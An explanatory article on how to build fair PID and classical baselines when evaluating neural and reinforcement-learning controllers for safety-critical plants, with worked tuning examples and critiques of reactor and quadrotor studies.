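# Comparing learned neural controllers with PID controllers in safety-critical control

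## PID controllers, neural controllers and the purposes of comparing them

A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller computes an actuator command from the present error, the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing. Nicolas Minorsky proposed it in 1922 for steering US Navy ships automatically, and according to Hägglund and Guzmán, in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, it still accounts for more than 90% of industrial control. A neural controller computes the command with a neural network trained on data or in simulation. Researchers who propose a neural controller for a reactor, an insulin pump or an aircraft often compare it with a baseline PID controller on the same task and report which did better. The significance of the result depends on what the baseline was meant to represent.

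### The feedback loop and the PID law

Cruise control in a car is a feedback loop. The driver chooses a speed, which engineers call the setpoint. A sensor measures the actual speed, and the controller subtracts it from the setpoint to get the error e, then uses e to compute a throttle command u. The car (called the "plant" in control engineering) responds, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats many times a second. When the road tilts upward, the car slows, the error grows and the controller opens the throttle, all without measuring the hill.

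The PID law turns the error into a command as follows:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Kp, Ki and Kd are the gains, and choosing them is called tuning.

The proportional term, Kp·e, grows with the error. By itself, it leaves a steady error whenever the plant needs sustained effort. In the cruise-control model in *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 0.5 of extra throttle to climb a 4° slope, on a scale where 1 is fully open. If Kp is 0.5 and the other two gains are zero, the controller supplies that extra throttle only while the error is 1 m/s, so the car climbs the whole hill 1 m/s too slowly. A larger Kp reduces this error but does not eliminate it, and the loop begins to oscillate. In another of the book's examples, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the change in setpoint, and at a gain of 8 the loop is unstable.

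The integral term removes the leftover error. Suppose the loop has settled, so that u and e are both constant. If e were not zero, its integral would keep changing and so would u, which contradicts the assumption that the loop has settled. So e must be zero. In the car, the integral term grows until it supplies the extra 0.5 of throttle without the proportional term, then stays constant. Åström and Murray point out that the argument holds even if the plant is nonlinear or its properties change over time. It assumes only that a steady state exists, which is not the case if, for example, the hill is too steep for the engine.

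The derivative term adds damping. The sum Kp·e + Kd·de/dt equals Kp times a straight-line forecast of the error Kd/Kp seconds ahead, so the controller reduces its command before the plant overshoots. Differentiation also amplifies sensor noise, and many engineers leave the derivative term out for that reason. Abramovitch (2025) writes in *Different Perceptions of PID Control in the Mechatronic and Process Control Worlds* that the vast majority of controllers called PID have the derivative gain set to zero and are really PI controllers.

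### What a working PID controller adds

The three-term formula is a poor description of the thing a plant engineer actually configures. Hägglund and Guzmán list a good many additions that a modern industrial PID controller includes or that engineers build around it, and a 2023 technical report from the International Society of Automation treats most of them as part of PID control. Five matter most for comparisons:

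- A derivative filter smooths the signal before or after differentiation, so that sensor noise does not shake the actuator.
- Anti-windup logic stops the integral from growing while the actuator sits at its limit.
- Gain scheduling switches or interpolates between sets of gains as operating conditions change, for instance with an aircraft's speed.
- Feedforward adds a command computed from a known setpoint or a measured disturbance before any error appears; a car with a gradient map could open the throttle at the foot of the hill.
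- Cascaded loops let one controller choose another's setpoint: a tank-level controller asks for a certain flow, and a faster flow controller moves the valve to deliver it.

Leaving anti-windup out of a PID controller can decide a comparison. Åström and Murray simulate a car meeting a 6° hill, steep enough to drive the throttle to its limit. Without anti-windup, the integral keeps growing for about 20 seconds, until the car is back at the set speed. The controller is then still commanding more than full throttle, so the car overshoots badly and takes about another 15 seconds to settle. Adding a single feedback path into the integrator removes the overshoot. Outperforming the version without anti-windup on this hill would therefore not show that a neural controller is better than a properly implemented PID controller.

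Hägglund and Guzmán add that PID controllers can switch between manual and automatic operation without a jump in the command, and that such functions are rare in controllers that people call more advanced. Plant operators rely on these functions every time they replace a sensor.

### How widely industry uses PID, and in what condition

Papers such as *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) still cite a survey in which 97% of regulatory controllers used PID. Regulatory controllers are the bottom layer of plant automation, the loops that each hold one flow, pressure or temperature at its setpoint. The figure is more than twenty years old and comes from *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, in which the Honeywell engineers Desborough and Miller reported on some 11,600 controllers at 18 sites in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper. They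 wrote that PID dominates because it works well in most applications, staff understand it, and every control system ships with it already programmed, whereas a different feedback algorithm could take up to a hundred times the effort to install.

Later evidence is consistent with this, though none of it is a count on the same scale. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, where 94.4% of the controllers were PI, 3.7% were PID and 1.9% used something more advanced. Samad (2018), in *IFAC Industry Committee*, presented a poll by the International Federation of Automatic Control in which 91% of respondents rated the current impact of PID as high and nobody rated it low. The share was 62% for model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly solves an optimisation over a short future horizon using a model of the plant. For future impact, the shares were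 85% for MPC and 78% for PID. The poll records the opinions of 66 people, over half of them with a background in the process industries and 14 with experience in aerospace. None of these sources gives a count of the controllers in insulin pumps or aircraft, so researchers in those fields need other evidence that their plants currently use PID.

Many of the installed loops run badly. Of 26,000 PID controllers, Desborough and Miller rated 16% excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The other 36% were effectively open loop because they were in manual mode or their output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the record. Some of these were meant to be open loop, such as a bypass controller that runs only at start-up. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Controller Performance Monitoring* (2019), a text that dates back to 2014, similarly reports that 40% of loops are satisfactory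 and as many as 60% have poor tuning, poor configuration or actuator problems.

The most favourable count of badly tuned loops comes from Nash (2020), whose company sells monitoring and tuning software. Across 116 plants, 20% of loops had gains more than two standard deviations from the range the software recommended, and another 25% had gains between one and two standard deviations from it. An often-repeated 1993 estimate put the share of badly tuned loops at 65%. Some of the improvement is probably real, but plants that buy monitoring software are likely to look after their loops better than most. Rice (2026), from the same company, still reports in *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line* that loops staff believed healthy often run at a fraction of their potential, but gives no percentages.

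Only some of these figures measure tuning. Nash compared gains with recommended gains, whereas Desborough and Miller graded the behaviour of the whole loop, which a sticking valve can ruin whatever the gains are. Their customers told them that retuning resolves only a small proportion of problems. Hägglund, in *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control*, recalls a paper-mill audit in which about 30% of loops had valves with too much friction or play. Read cautiously, the figures suggest that at least a fifth of installed process loops have gains an engineer ought to change, and that many of the other bad loops would stay bad after retuning or after a neural network replaced the PID controller.

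### How a neural controller comes about

A neural controller maps measurements to actuator commands through a network with thousands or more adjustable weights. There are two main ways to set the weights.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the network learns by trial and error, nearly always in simulation at first. For the car, the designer would write a reward for each time step, perhaps minus the squared speed error minus a small charge for jerky throttle. The network receives the measurements and issues a command, the simulator advances the car by one step, and the program records the reward. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, set out the quantity that training tries to maximise:

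V = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and E is the average over everything random in the simulation. In the common actor-critic methods, a second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. The algorithm then adjusts the controller's weights to favour actions with higher estimates and repeats the process, often over millions of steps. The designer does not need to know the plant's equations if there is a simulator or if it is feasible to experiment on the real plant.

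The other way to train a neural controller is by imitation. An expert, either a human operator or an existing controller, runs the plant while a computer records pairs of states and commands. Supervised learning then fits the network to those pairs. The expert is often a model predictive controller (MPC), which solves an optimisation problem at every step. This can be too slow for the available hardware, whereas evaluating a network is quick. The copy is never exact, and small errors can take the plant into states that are not in the recordings. When a network trained to copy an MPC outperforms a PID controller, most of the improvement may come from the MPC.

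Neither route produces integral action automatically. A network that computes its command only from present measurements, without memory or accumulated error as an input, will leave a steady offset under an unmeasured load, for the same reason a proportional controller does.

### What "safety-critical" demands

A control task is safety-critical if a failure can kill or injure people or destroy the system being controlled. The people responsible for such a task need good average performance, but they also need a bound on severe failures. They must have reason to believe that a patient's glucose level, a reactor's core temperature or an aircraft's angle of attack will leave its permitted range at no more than a very low, stated rate.

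An average can hide a rare failure. For example, one controller might incur a penalty of 1.00 per run and never fail, while a rival incurs 0.98 on ordinary runs but loses the plant once in 100,000. If the designer set the penalty for losing the plant at 1,000, the rival's average penalty is 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, and training by expected reward will select the rival. A test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly include no failures and would show the rival 2% ahead.

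Control theorists write safety limits separately from the control objective. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) formulates them as constraints that the controller has to satisfy whatever it does for the objective. Its overview of methods lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the plant, as "none intrinsic". For imitation learning, it lists constraint satisfaction if the designer adds robustness margins or a step that projects unsafe commands back into the permitted set.

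The PID formula does not guarantee stability either, as the unstable loop at a gain of 8 shows. Its advantage is that engineers have long-established methods for using a model of the plant to calculate how much extra gain or delay would make the loop unstable. A table of average errors does not show whether either controller is safe.

### Three purposes of a PID baseline

Researchers include a PID baseline for at least three purposes, often without stating which. The same results support different claims depending on the purpose.

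| The PID baseline serves as | A win for the neural controller supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|
| a check that the task is not trivial | "Training produced a working controller, on a task that this simple feedback law handles less well" | "Neural control is better than PID control" |
| a stand-in for the incumbent, the controller in service today | "Replacing the present controller would improve this plant" | "The improvement requires a neural network" |
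| a stand-in for the best classical method | "Learning achieves something here that classical design does not" | "The plant's owner would gain by switching" |

A triviality check can be rough, with default gains and an hour's adjustment. If a hastily tuned PID controller matches the network, the task is easy and the paper has little to show. If the PID controller does worse, the task may be hard or the gains may be bad, and the check does not show which. Such a check belongs in almost every paper on neural control, but reporting its result in the abstract as a percentage improvement over PID is misleading, because the difference may be due to poor tuning.

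When the PID baseline represents the controller already installed on a plant, it should match that controller rather than perform as well as possible. It should use the same gains, filters, schedules and limits, including any bad tuning, because the claim is about what would change if somebody replaced the installed controller. Many installed loops need attention, so a neural controller may well beat the existing one by a wide margin, and that margin is real to the plant's owner. But a technician might have achieved the same improvement in an afternoon by changing the gains. The margin also won't carry over from simulation to the plant if the loop's real trouble is a sticking valve that the simulator left out.

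The claim about the best classical method is the most ambitious and requires the strongest baseline. The PID controller must be carefully tuned, include every addition that a competent engineer would use on that plant, and be the right classical method for it. There is a decent case that PID is the right method for single loops. Hägglund and Guzmán describe a study by Soltesz and Cervin, who compared PID with linear controllers of arbitrarily high complexity on 124 stable processes typical of industry, under reasonable robustness constraints. The more complex controllers never reduced the integral of the absolute error after a sudden load disturbance by more than 50% relative to PID. Hägglund and Guzmán call this close to optimal, which is generous, since halving the error would matter in many plants. Still, if a paper reports that a network cut this kind of error by 80% on a similar plant,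 the likeliest explanations are a badly tuned baseline, extra information for the network, or a loop that tolerates less delay and modelling error.

For a plant with many interacting inputs and outputs, hard constraints or severe nonlinearity, PID can no longer be assumed to be the best classical method. Even Hägglund and Guzmán, who are strong advocates of PID, concede that a single PID controller cannot compete with MPC on large, complex problems. If a neural controller beats a single well-tuned PID loop on such a plant, that is little evidence that it beats classical control. Supporting that claim would require a comparison with MPC, or with the cascaded and decoupled PID structures that engineers build for such plants.

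## How well the PID baseline is built and tuned

A PID controller can score very differently on the same plant depending on how its gains are chosen. Readers can learn little from a reported win over "a tuned PID controller" unless the paper also explains who or what tuned it, towards which goal and with how much effort. Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021), in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, sort traditional tuning methods into heuristic tuning, rules based on a simple model, and optimisation. All three appear in papers on neural control.

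### Tuning by hand

Heuristic tuning is trial and error by someone who knows what each term does. A typical procedure starts with the integral and derivative gains at zero. The engineer raises Kp until the response to a small setpoint step is quick but starts to oscillate, then cuts Kp by perhaps half. The engineer then adds integral action until the leftover error disappears fast enough, and adds derivative action only if the overshoot is still too large and the sensor noise is low enough.

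Lakhani and colleagues describe this tuning method as easy to carry out but slow, with no guarantee of a robust or optimal result. The gains also depend on the patience of the person tuning them, who, in a paper that proposes a neural controller, usually hopes the PID controller will perform worse. A researcher who spends an hour adjusting the PID gains and a month adjusting the network's settings biases the comparison toward the network, even without meaning to.

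### Tuning by rule, with a worked example

Tuning rules remove much of that discretion by using formulas to calculate the gains from a few measurements of the plant. Two people who apply the same rule to the same measurements get the same controller, but the gains still vary from rule to rule.

Take the plant e^(-s)/(10s+1), a common approximation for a heater or a tank. After a step in the actuator command, the output does nothing for 1 second (the delay θ). It then moves towards its new value along an exponential curve, covering 63% of the distance in the next 10 seconds (the time constant T). One unit of command eventually produces one unit of output, so the steady-state gain K is 1. The controller is a PI controller, with its law written in the form that tuning rules use:

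u = Kp·(e + (1/Ti)·∫e dt)

Ti is the integral time, equal to Kp/Ki in the earlier notation. A shorter Ti means stronger integral action.

John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published the best-known rules in 1942. For their step-response method, the engineer puts the controller in manual, steps the actuator and reads K, θ and T off the recorded curve. The PI gains are then

Kp = 0.9·T/(K·θ) and Ti = θ/0.3,

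which gives Kp = 9 and Ti = 3.33 seconds here. Their other method leaves the loop closed. With proportional action only, the engineer raises the gain until the loop oscillates steadily, notes that gain (Ku) and the period of the oscillation (Pu), and sets Kp = 0.45·Ku and Ti = Pu/1.2. The example plant oscillates at a gain of about 16.3 with a period of 3.85 seconds, so this method gives Kp = 7.4 and Ti = 3.2. Ziegler and Nichols aimed for a response in which each peak is a quarter the height of the one before, which most engineers today would consider too lively.

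Sigurd Skogestad's SIMC rule, from 2003, uses the same three measurements but adds a choice. The engineer picks τc, the time constant the closed loop should have, and computes

Kp = T/(K·(τc + θ)) and Ti = the smaller of T and 4·(τc + θ).

Skogestad's default for tight control is τc = θ. For the example plant that gives Kp = 10/2 = 5 and Ti = 8 seconds.

Suppose a constant load disturbance of one unit enters at the plant's input. Once the loop has settled at zero error, only the integral term cancels the disturbance. That term is (Kp/Ti)·∫e dt, and setting it equal to 1 gives an integrated error of Ti/Kp.

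| Tuning rule | Kp | Ti (s) | Integrated error after a unit load step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler–Nichols, step response | 9 | 3.33 | 0.37 |
| Ziegler–Nichols, steady oscillation | 7.4 | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| SIMC, τc = 1 s (default) | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| SIMC, τc = 3 s | 2.5 | 10 | 4.0 |

The choice between two textbook rules changes the baseline's score by a factor of more than four. A neural controller that scored 0.8 on this test would have about half the error of the default SIMC baseline but about twice that of the Ziegler–Nichols one. Including the last row widens the range to a factor of more than ten. A process engineer could justify τc = 3 seconds as a way to keep actuator movement smooth, but a researcher could use the same justification for choosing a baseline that is easy to beat.

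Because Ti/Kp is an integral of signed error, swings above and below the setpoint can cancel. This hardly affects the comparison for load disturbances, where the Ziegler–Nichols loop's simulated integral of absolute error is about 0.4, still a quarter of the SIMC figure. It matters a great deal for a unit setpoint step, where the Ziegler–Nichols loop overshoots by about 70% and accumulates an absolute error of about 3.6, compared with about 8% and 2.5 for the SIMC loop. Ziegler–Nichols is therefore the better baseline for rejecting disturbances but the worse one for following setpoints, unless the engineer also filters the setpoint, which reduces the overshoot without changing the response to loads. The Ziegler–Nichols gains also leave the loop much closer to instability, which the error scores do not measure.

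Lakhani and colleagues point out that tuning rules are sensitive to differences between the real process and the simple model fitted to it. The formulas above assume one delay and one time constant, so a rule-based setting is at best a starting point for an aircraft with a lightly damped structural mode or a patient whose glucose responds to insulin over hours.

### Tuning by search

In tuning by optimisation, the researcher tests candidate gains directly on a simulator instead of calculating them from the simple model. The most basic method is a grid search, in which the researcher picks a range for each gain, divides it into steps (usually by equal ratios, since useful gains can span several orders of magnitude), simulates every combination and keeps the best. With 20 values per gain, a PI controller needs 400 simulations and a PID controller 8,000. Two PID loops tuned together have six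 gains and need 64 million, so grid search is practical only for single loops. If the best point lies on the edge of the grid, the range was too narrow and the researcher has to extend the search beyond it.

Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer trials. It works as follows:

1. Simulate a handful of gain settings and record their scores.
2. Fit a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, that predicts the score at every untried setting together with an uncertainty.
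3. Choose the next setting where the prediction is good, the uncertainty is large, or both, so that a trial there has the best chance of improving on the record.
4. Simulate it, add the result to the data and repeat until the trials run out or the scores stop improving.

Lakhani and colleagues say the practical drawback of optimisation-based tuning is that it needs a sufficiently accurate model. Most studies of neural controllers avoid this drawback because the researchers already have the simulator on which they trained the network. They can replace the network with a PID controller in the same simulator and use an optimiser to find the gains that maximise the same reward. This removes the suspicion that only the network was optimised for the test. A drone study by Kunapuli and colleagues, discussed in the next section, measures how much such differences matter.

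A search will exploit whatever the objective leaves out, so if the reward has no penalty for oscillation or violent actuator movement, the optimised PID controller may score well in simulation by behaving in ways that no engineer would accept on a plant. On the example plant, the PI gains that minimise absolute error after a load step are close to the Ziegler–Nichols gains, which have a thin stability margin. A network trained on the same reward may have the same faults, so the comparison stays even, but neither controller would be fit to install.

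Trials on real equipment are also risky because some candidate gains will make the loop unstable. Lakhani and colleagues, who use reinforcement learning to choose the gains, start from a conservative PID controller known to be stable. They switch back to it mid-trial as soon as the accumulated error exceeds that controller's own. This conservative controller is a safe fallback, but it would be a poor baseline for a claim about the best that PID can do.

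### A reactor study whose "PID" had no feedback

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Nuclear Reactor Control* (posted December 2025, revised 2026), Lee, Kobayashi and colleagues use the label "PID" for something far from a PID controller. They trained a language model with 360 million parameters to move control rods in a pressurised-water reactor simulated with the open-source code KOMODO. Given the present power and a target power, the model outputs a final position, a start time and a speed for each of two banks of rods. The simulator carries out the command, and a run succeeds if the final power is within 5% of the target.

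Over 2,000 test runs the success rates were:

| Controller | Simulated examples used to fit it | Success within ±5% |
|---|---|---|
| "Single-gain PID" | 6 | 40.7% |
| "Gain-scheduled PID", six gains | 40 | 75.8% |
| Language model | 100,000 | 97.4% |

Neither of the controllers labelled PID is a PID controller. KOMODO accepts one rod command at the start, computes the whole transient and returns the final power. It exposes nothing in between, so no controller can measure an error during the run and correct it. Lee and colleagues explain this in the revised paper. They gave the baselines the same one-shot form as the language model to keep the comparison even, and kept the name "PID" for continuity with their earlier wording. The single-gain baseline computes

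Δs = Kp·(P_target − P_initial)

once, where Δs is the distance to move the second rod bank. If that bank reaches the end of its travel, the remaining movement passes to the other bank. There is no integral term, no derivative term and no feedback. The authors also use the phrase "closed-loop" throughout, but by it they mean that the simulator executes the command and scores the outcome.

A real PID loop could easily hit the target by moving the rods until the measured power was right. The baseline's 59% failure rate instead measures how well one straight line through the origin approximates the reactor's curved response to rod movement, so it can't be used to predict how a PID controller would perform on a reactor.

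Replacing the one line with six, for small, medium and large power changes in each direction, closed more than 60% of the gap to the language model. The scheduled baseline succeeded every time in four of the six regimes and at least 66% of the time in a fifth. Most of its shortfall came from large power decreases, where it succeeded 16.9% of the time. At least one of the four perfect regimes must have been for small changes, where the language model did worst, succeeding 86% of the time over both directions.

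Lee and colleagues say the baseline failed on large power decreases because the effect of deep rod insertion saturates, a physical limit, and conclude that the language model's advantage does not come from a weak baseline. The results do not support this explanation, because the language model succeeded on all large changes with the same two banks of rods. The PID gains came from a sweep of rod movements between 25 steps in and 15 steps out. If cutting power by 30% to 50% takes more than 25 steps of insertion, the sweep did not include the manoeuvres on which the baseline failed.

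The paper also omits a stronger classical baseline that would have been easy to build. In the main test, every run starts at the same power with the rods in the same positions, so the target is the only input that varies. An engineer could simulate a range of rod movements once, tabulate the final powers, and interpolate to find the movement for each target. The second bank has only 181 whole-step positions, and the language model moved that bank alone in 76.1% of its runs, so a table of a few hundred simulations might well match the model on most targets.

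The paper acknowledges that its proportional controller is "not representative of state-of-the-art classical control practice" and does not claim dominance over modern classical control. The comparison is meant only to confirm that the learned policy is not trivial, and the paper leaves a comparison with gain-scheduled MPC and other learning methods to a separate study. A success rate of 40.7% or 75.8% is adequate for a baseline with that purpose.

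The first version seems to have been less careful. Its methods section already disclosed that the controller was proportional and that its gain came from six scenarios. But it listed no scheduled controller, gave the single-gain success rate as 43.8%, and concluded that "classical feedback" is limited by its linear approximation. It also reported a 30-fold reduction in 95th-percentile error "relative to PID". The revision appears to have added the scheduled baseline and the plain statement that no feedback took place, though it kept the remark about the limits of classical feedback. Anyone who cites the early numbers as evidence against PID control is citing a comparison that the authors have since narrowed.

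### Giving PID as many samples as the network

Char and Schneider (2023), in *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks*, prepared their baseline much more carefully, although they used PID only as a reference point. They studied how a network should summarise past measurements and tested several designs on tracking tasks. These included pushing a mass on a spring to a target position, a harder version with two masses coupled by springs, and controlling the plasma in a simulated fusion device.

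The PID baseline was tuned by Bayesian optimisation, with three gains for tasks with one controlled quantity and six for tasks with two. Each set of gains was scored by its average reward over 100 settings of targets and plant parameters, separate from the 100 settings in the final test. The optimiser had the same sample budget as each reinforcement learning method, a million time steps. An episode of the spring tasks lasts 100 steps, so scoring one set of gains takes 10,000 steps. The budget therefore allows about 100 sets, which is ample for tuning three gains but a little low for six.

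The authors also disclose that they chose the search limits by eye, which in their words "potentially preferably skews performance". They seem to mean that the limits may favour PID, because someone who knows roughly where good gains lie has already narrowed the search. Limits chosen by eye could also exclude the best gains. Readers could tell which had happened if the paper listed the final gains beside the limits, since gains very close to a limit would suggest that better ones lay beyond it.

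Results against this baseline were mixed. Scores were scaled so that the worst method on each task gets 0 and the best gets 100. On the single mass with fixed parameters, PID scored 0, and the best network, which received the same three error terms that a PID controller uses, scored 100. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain PID's result, because an optimiser with ample samples chose the gains, but the two controllers also differed in how they commanded the force, which a later section discusses. On the two coupled masses, PID averaged 51 over five combinations of training and test conditions. A network with a standard recurrent memory averaged 18 and scored lower than the two independent PID loops in every combination. With hastily chosen gains, the PID loops might have come last there too, which would have hidden one of the paper's more useful findings, that a popular network design can do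 worse than the controller it is supposed to replace.

### What an equal tuning budget means

Char and Schneider equalised samples, meaning time steps of simulated experience. Samples are the easiest budget to count and often the most limiting one for controllers that must learn on real equipment. In the reactor study, the baselines used 6 or 40 examples, while the language model used 100,000. The extra data helped the language model, but it also needed far more data than the baselines to compete with them. When Lee and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples, it succeeded in 36.9% of runs, fewer than the straight line fitted to six. With 10,000 it reached 83.9% and beat the scheduled baseline. With only 40, it would presumably have learned nothing useful.

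Training a neural controller can take much more computation than tuning a PID controller on the same number of samples. On the coupled-mass task, the networks in Char and Schneider's study took between about 4.5 and 21 hours to train on a million time steps, depending on their design. Tuning a PID controller on the same number of steps involves no weight updates, and the only computation beyond the simulation is the optimiser's choice of about a hundred trial points. Matching the hours instead of the steps would therefore give PID many more trials, but most would be wasted because a search over three gains soon stops finding improvements.

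Engineering hours are the hardest to count, and papers rarely report them. They include time spent designing the reward, choosing the network's architecture, and running failed experiments before the published one. Char and Schneider developed their methods on a separate set of 100 settings with three training seeds, which is good practice, but the million steps don't include those runs. Lee and colleagues report six hours of training on one consumer graphics card, but that excludes the work of devising a two-stage training scheme, without which the model almost never succeeded. The PID baseline also required some engineering knowledge, since Char and Schneider set its search limits by eye, but this perhaps took only a few minutes.

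A serious objection to equal tuning budgets is that PID is attractive partly because of how little tuning it needs. A technician can run a step test, apply a tuning rule and have a usable loop the same day, and Desborough and Miller's estimate of installation effort is consistent with this. If researchers spend a million simulated steps tuning PID, they hide this practical advantage and compare the network with a controller that few plants will ever have.

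The objection is right about tuning effort but does not justify a weak baseline. The optimiser can be allowed many trials for PID without having to use them all. If the score stops improving after 40 trials, researchers can report that as evidence that PID needs little tuning. If the score keeps improving, a baseline tuned with 40 trials would have understated what PID can do. Researchers cannot fairly allow PID few trials and the network many, and then credit the difference in performance to the network's structure.

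Comparing the network with two PID baselines resolves most of the doubt about tuning. One baseline has gains from a standard rule and a step test, as a commissioning engineer would set them. An optimiser tunes the other on the network's objective until the score stops improving. The difference between the baselines' scores measures the benefit of better tuning, and the difference between the optimised PID controller and the network measures what the network adds. On the example plant under load disturbances, the default SIMC gains would give an error score of 1.6 and the optimised gains about 0.4. A network that scored 0.35 would cut the error by 78% relative to the default gains and by about 12% relative to the optimised ones, so readers need both figures. A study of a wheeled loader, discussed later for its metrics, includes three PID tunings.

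### When plain PID is the wrong classical baseline

Tuning cannot fix a PID baseline if no single set of gains suits the whole task, usually because the plant's behaviour changes with its operating condition. Suppose the example plant's gain K is 1 at low load and 3 at high load. The SIMC rule gives Kp = 5 at low load and Kp = 1.67 at high load, with Ti = 8 in both cases. A fixed controller with Kp = 5 would be almost unstable at high load, so a careful engineer would use 1.67 everywhere. At low load, the integrated error after a disturbance is then 8/1.67 = 4.8, three times its value with Kp = 5. A gain-scheduled controller, which needs only a two-row table to choose Kp from the load, removes this threefold increase. A neural network that receives the load as an input would do the same, and a paper that compared it only with the fixed controller would credit the network with an improvement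 that gain scheduling also provides.

Gain scheduling is therefore the right baseline whenever a measurable quantity, such as airspeed, reactor power or a patient's body weight, predicts how the plant will respond. The rise from 40.7% to 75.8% in the reactor study illustrates this even without feedback. If no measurable quantity predicts the response, an adaptive controller that estimates the plant's behaviour as it runs is the more relevant classical baseline.

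Interacting loops are another reason to go beyond plain PID. Char and Schneider used two separate PID controllers for two masses joined by a spring, and noted that these controllers don't account for how pushing one mass disturbs the other. They acknowledged that more sophisticated extensions exist but kept plain PID as a reference point, which was reasonable for their purpose. However, a network that beats two independent loops on such a plant may only have learned to coordinate the actuators, which a decoupled PID design or an MPC would also do.

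MPC is the natural baseline when the controller has to respect limits that it will reach only later, or when future conditions are known in advance. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) gives an example from the same kind of reactor that Lee and colleagues studied. The reactor has to follow a changing demand from the turbine, which the controller receives 30 minutes ahead. The controller adds or dilutes boron in the coolant, which takes effect slowly, and it must keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within 5% of a reference value. A PID controller on that balance would act only after an error appeared, and it cannot represent the limit. In the plant, a human operator decides on the boron, so a PID baseline would not represent current practice either.

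Beja-Battais and colleagues measured their networks against a nonlinear MPC, which the networks had learned to imitate. The MPC plans 30 minutes ahead in one-minute steps and can take up to a minute to compute each plan. Over 500 simulated runs and 20 training seeds, the networks came close to its performance with about a fifteenth of the computation, but broke the limit in a few percent of runs. When the MPC took over whenever a safety check rejected the network's plan, at least 99.8% of runs stayed within the limit and the system was still 6.8 times faster than the MPC alone. This baseline can test their claim that the networks are faster and nearly as good. A large improvement over PID on the same task would not have shown whether the network was any good.

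An MPC baseline can be as badly built as a PID one. Its horizon may be too short, its cost function may differ from the reward used to train the network, or its solver may stop before it finds a good solution. Beja-Battais and colleagues limited their solver to 30 iterations per solution to keep it fast, so their reference is somewhat short of optimal. An MPC can also be unrealistically strong in simulation, where its internal model may use the same equations that simulate the plant. A network trained on those equations shares that advantage, but a PID controller tuned from a step test does not.

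## Giving both controllers the same objective, practice tasks and view of the path ahead

A comparison is unfair if researchers tune the two controllers on different tasks, even with equal tuning budgets. A team might train its network on fast, curved flights, using the same reward it later reports in the results, but use gains for its classical baseline that were tuned while hovering. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) measured how much such differences hurt performance on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Their classical baseline was a geometric controller, which is closely related to PID but much stronger on this task.

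### How the geometric controller works

A quadrotor can push only along its own vertical axis, so it has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The geometric controller handles this with two nested loops:

1. The position loop computes the acceleration the drone should have, a = −Kp·(p − p_ref) − Kv·(v − v_ref) + a_ref + g. Here p and v are the drone's position and velocity, p_ref, v_ref and a_ref are the position, velocity and acceleration of the reference trajectory, and g is the upward acceleration that cancels gravity.
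2. The controller works out which orientation would point the thrust along a while keeping the requested heading.
3. The attitude loop computes a turning moment from the errors in orientation and angular velocity. It adds feedforward terms for how the desired orientation is about to change.
4. The controller scales the results by the drone's mass and moments of inertia and sends out a total thrust and a moment.

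Each loop is proportional-derivative, with no integral term. Unlike a PID controller, the geometric controller contains a model of the vehicle, and it treats orientation as a single rotation instead of three separate angles, so it still works when the drone is far from level. Its feedforward terms also need derivatives of the reference trajectory, up to the fourth derivative of position.

The feedforward acceleration a_ref can greatly reduce tracking error. Suppose a drone that can tilt instantly has to sweep back and forth along a line, 1 m to either side of the centre, every 3.1 seconds. With Kp = 6 and Kv = 4, the position error shrinks to zero with feedforward but peaks at 0.49 m without it. Replacing feedforward with an integral term with a gain of 1.5 raises the peak error slightly, to 0.53 m, because the error keeps changing sign and the integral always responds late.

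### Three asymmetries in earlier comparisons

Kunapuli and colleagues surveyed twelve papers on quadrotor tracking. They checked whether each controller was optimised for the objective used to score it, whether it was tuned or trained on trajectories like those in the test, and whether it received information about the upcoming path. They argue that RL controllers often had these advantages when the classical baseline did not.

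Five of the twelve papers proposed classical controllers and had no learned one. Three of the seven RL papers had no geometric baseline. That leaves four papers with a direct comparison. The oldest is *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* by Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019), who flew one network on three sizes of drone. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2023), in *Learning to Fly in Seconds*, trained a network in 18 seconds on a laptop. Huang, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *DATT*, trained one to follow paths with corners too sharp for any drone to fly exactly. Dionigi, Costante and Loianno (2024), in *The Power of Input*, compared different sets of inputs to the network. The survey classifies them as follows:

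| Paper | Optimised for the scored objective | Practised on the scored task | Received the upcoming path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molchanov and colleagues | RL only | neither | neither |
| Eschmann and colleagues | RL only | neither | neither |
| Huang and colleagues | RL only | RL only | RL fully, baseline partly |
| Dionigi and colleagues | RL only | neither | neither |

Only the first asymmetry, that nobody optimised the classical gains for the score, appears in all four papers. The other two, in practice tasks and view of the path ahead, appear only in the study by Huang and colleagues. In the remaining three papers, the network was trained on hovering or on returning to a point, and it had no more information about the path ahead than the baseline did. The survey therefore supports the paper's general warning only for the first asymmetry.

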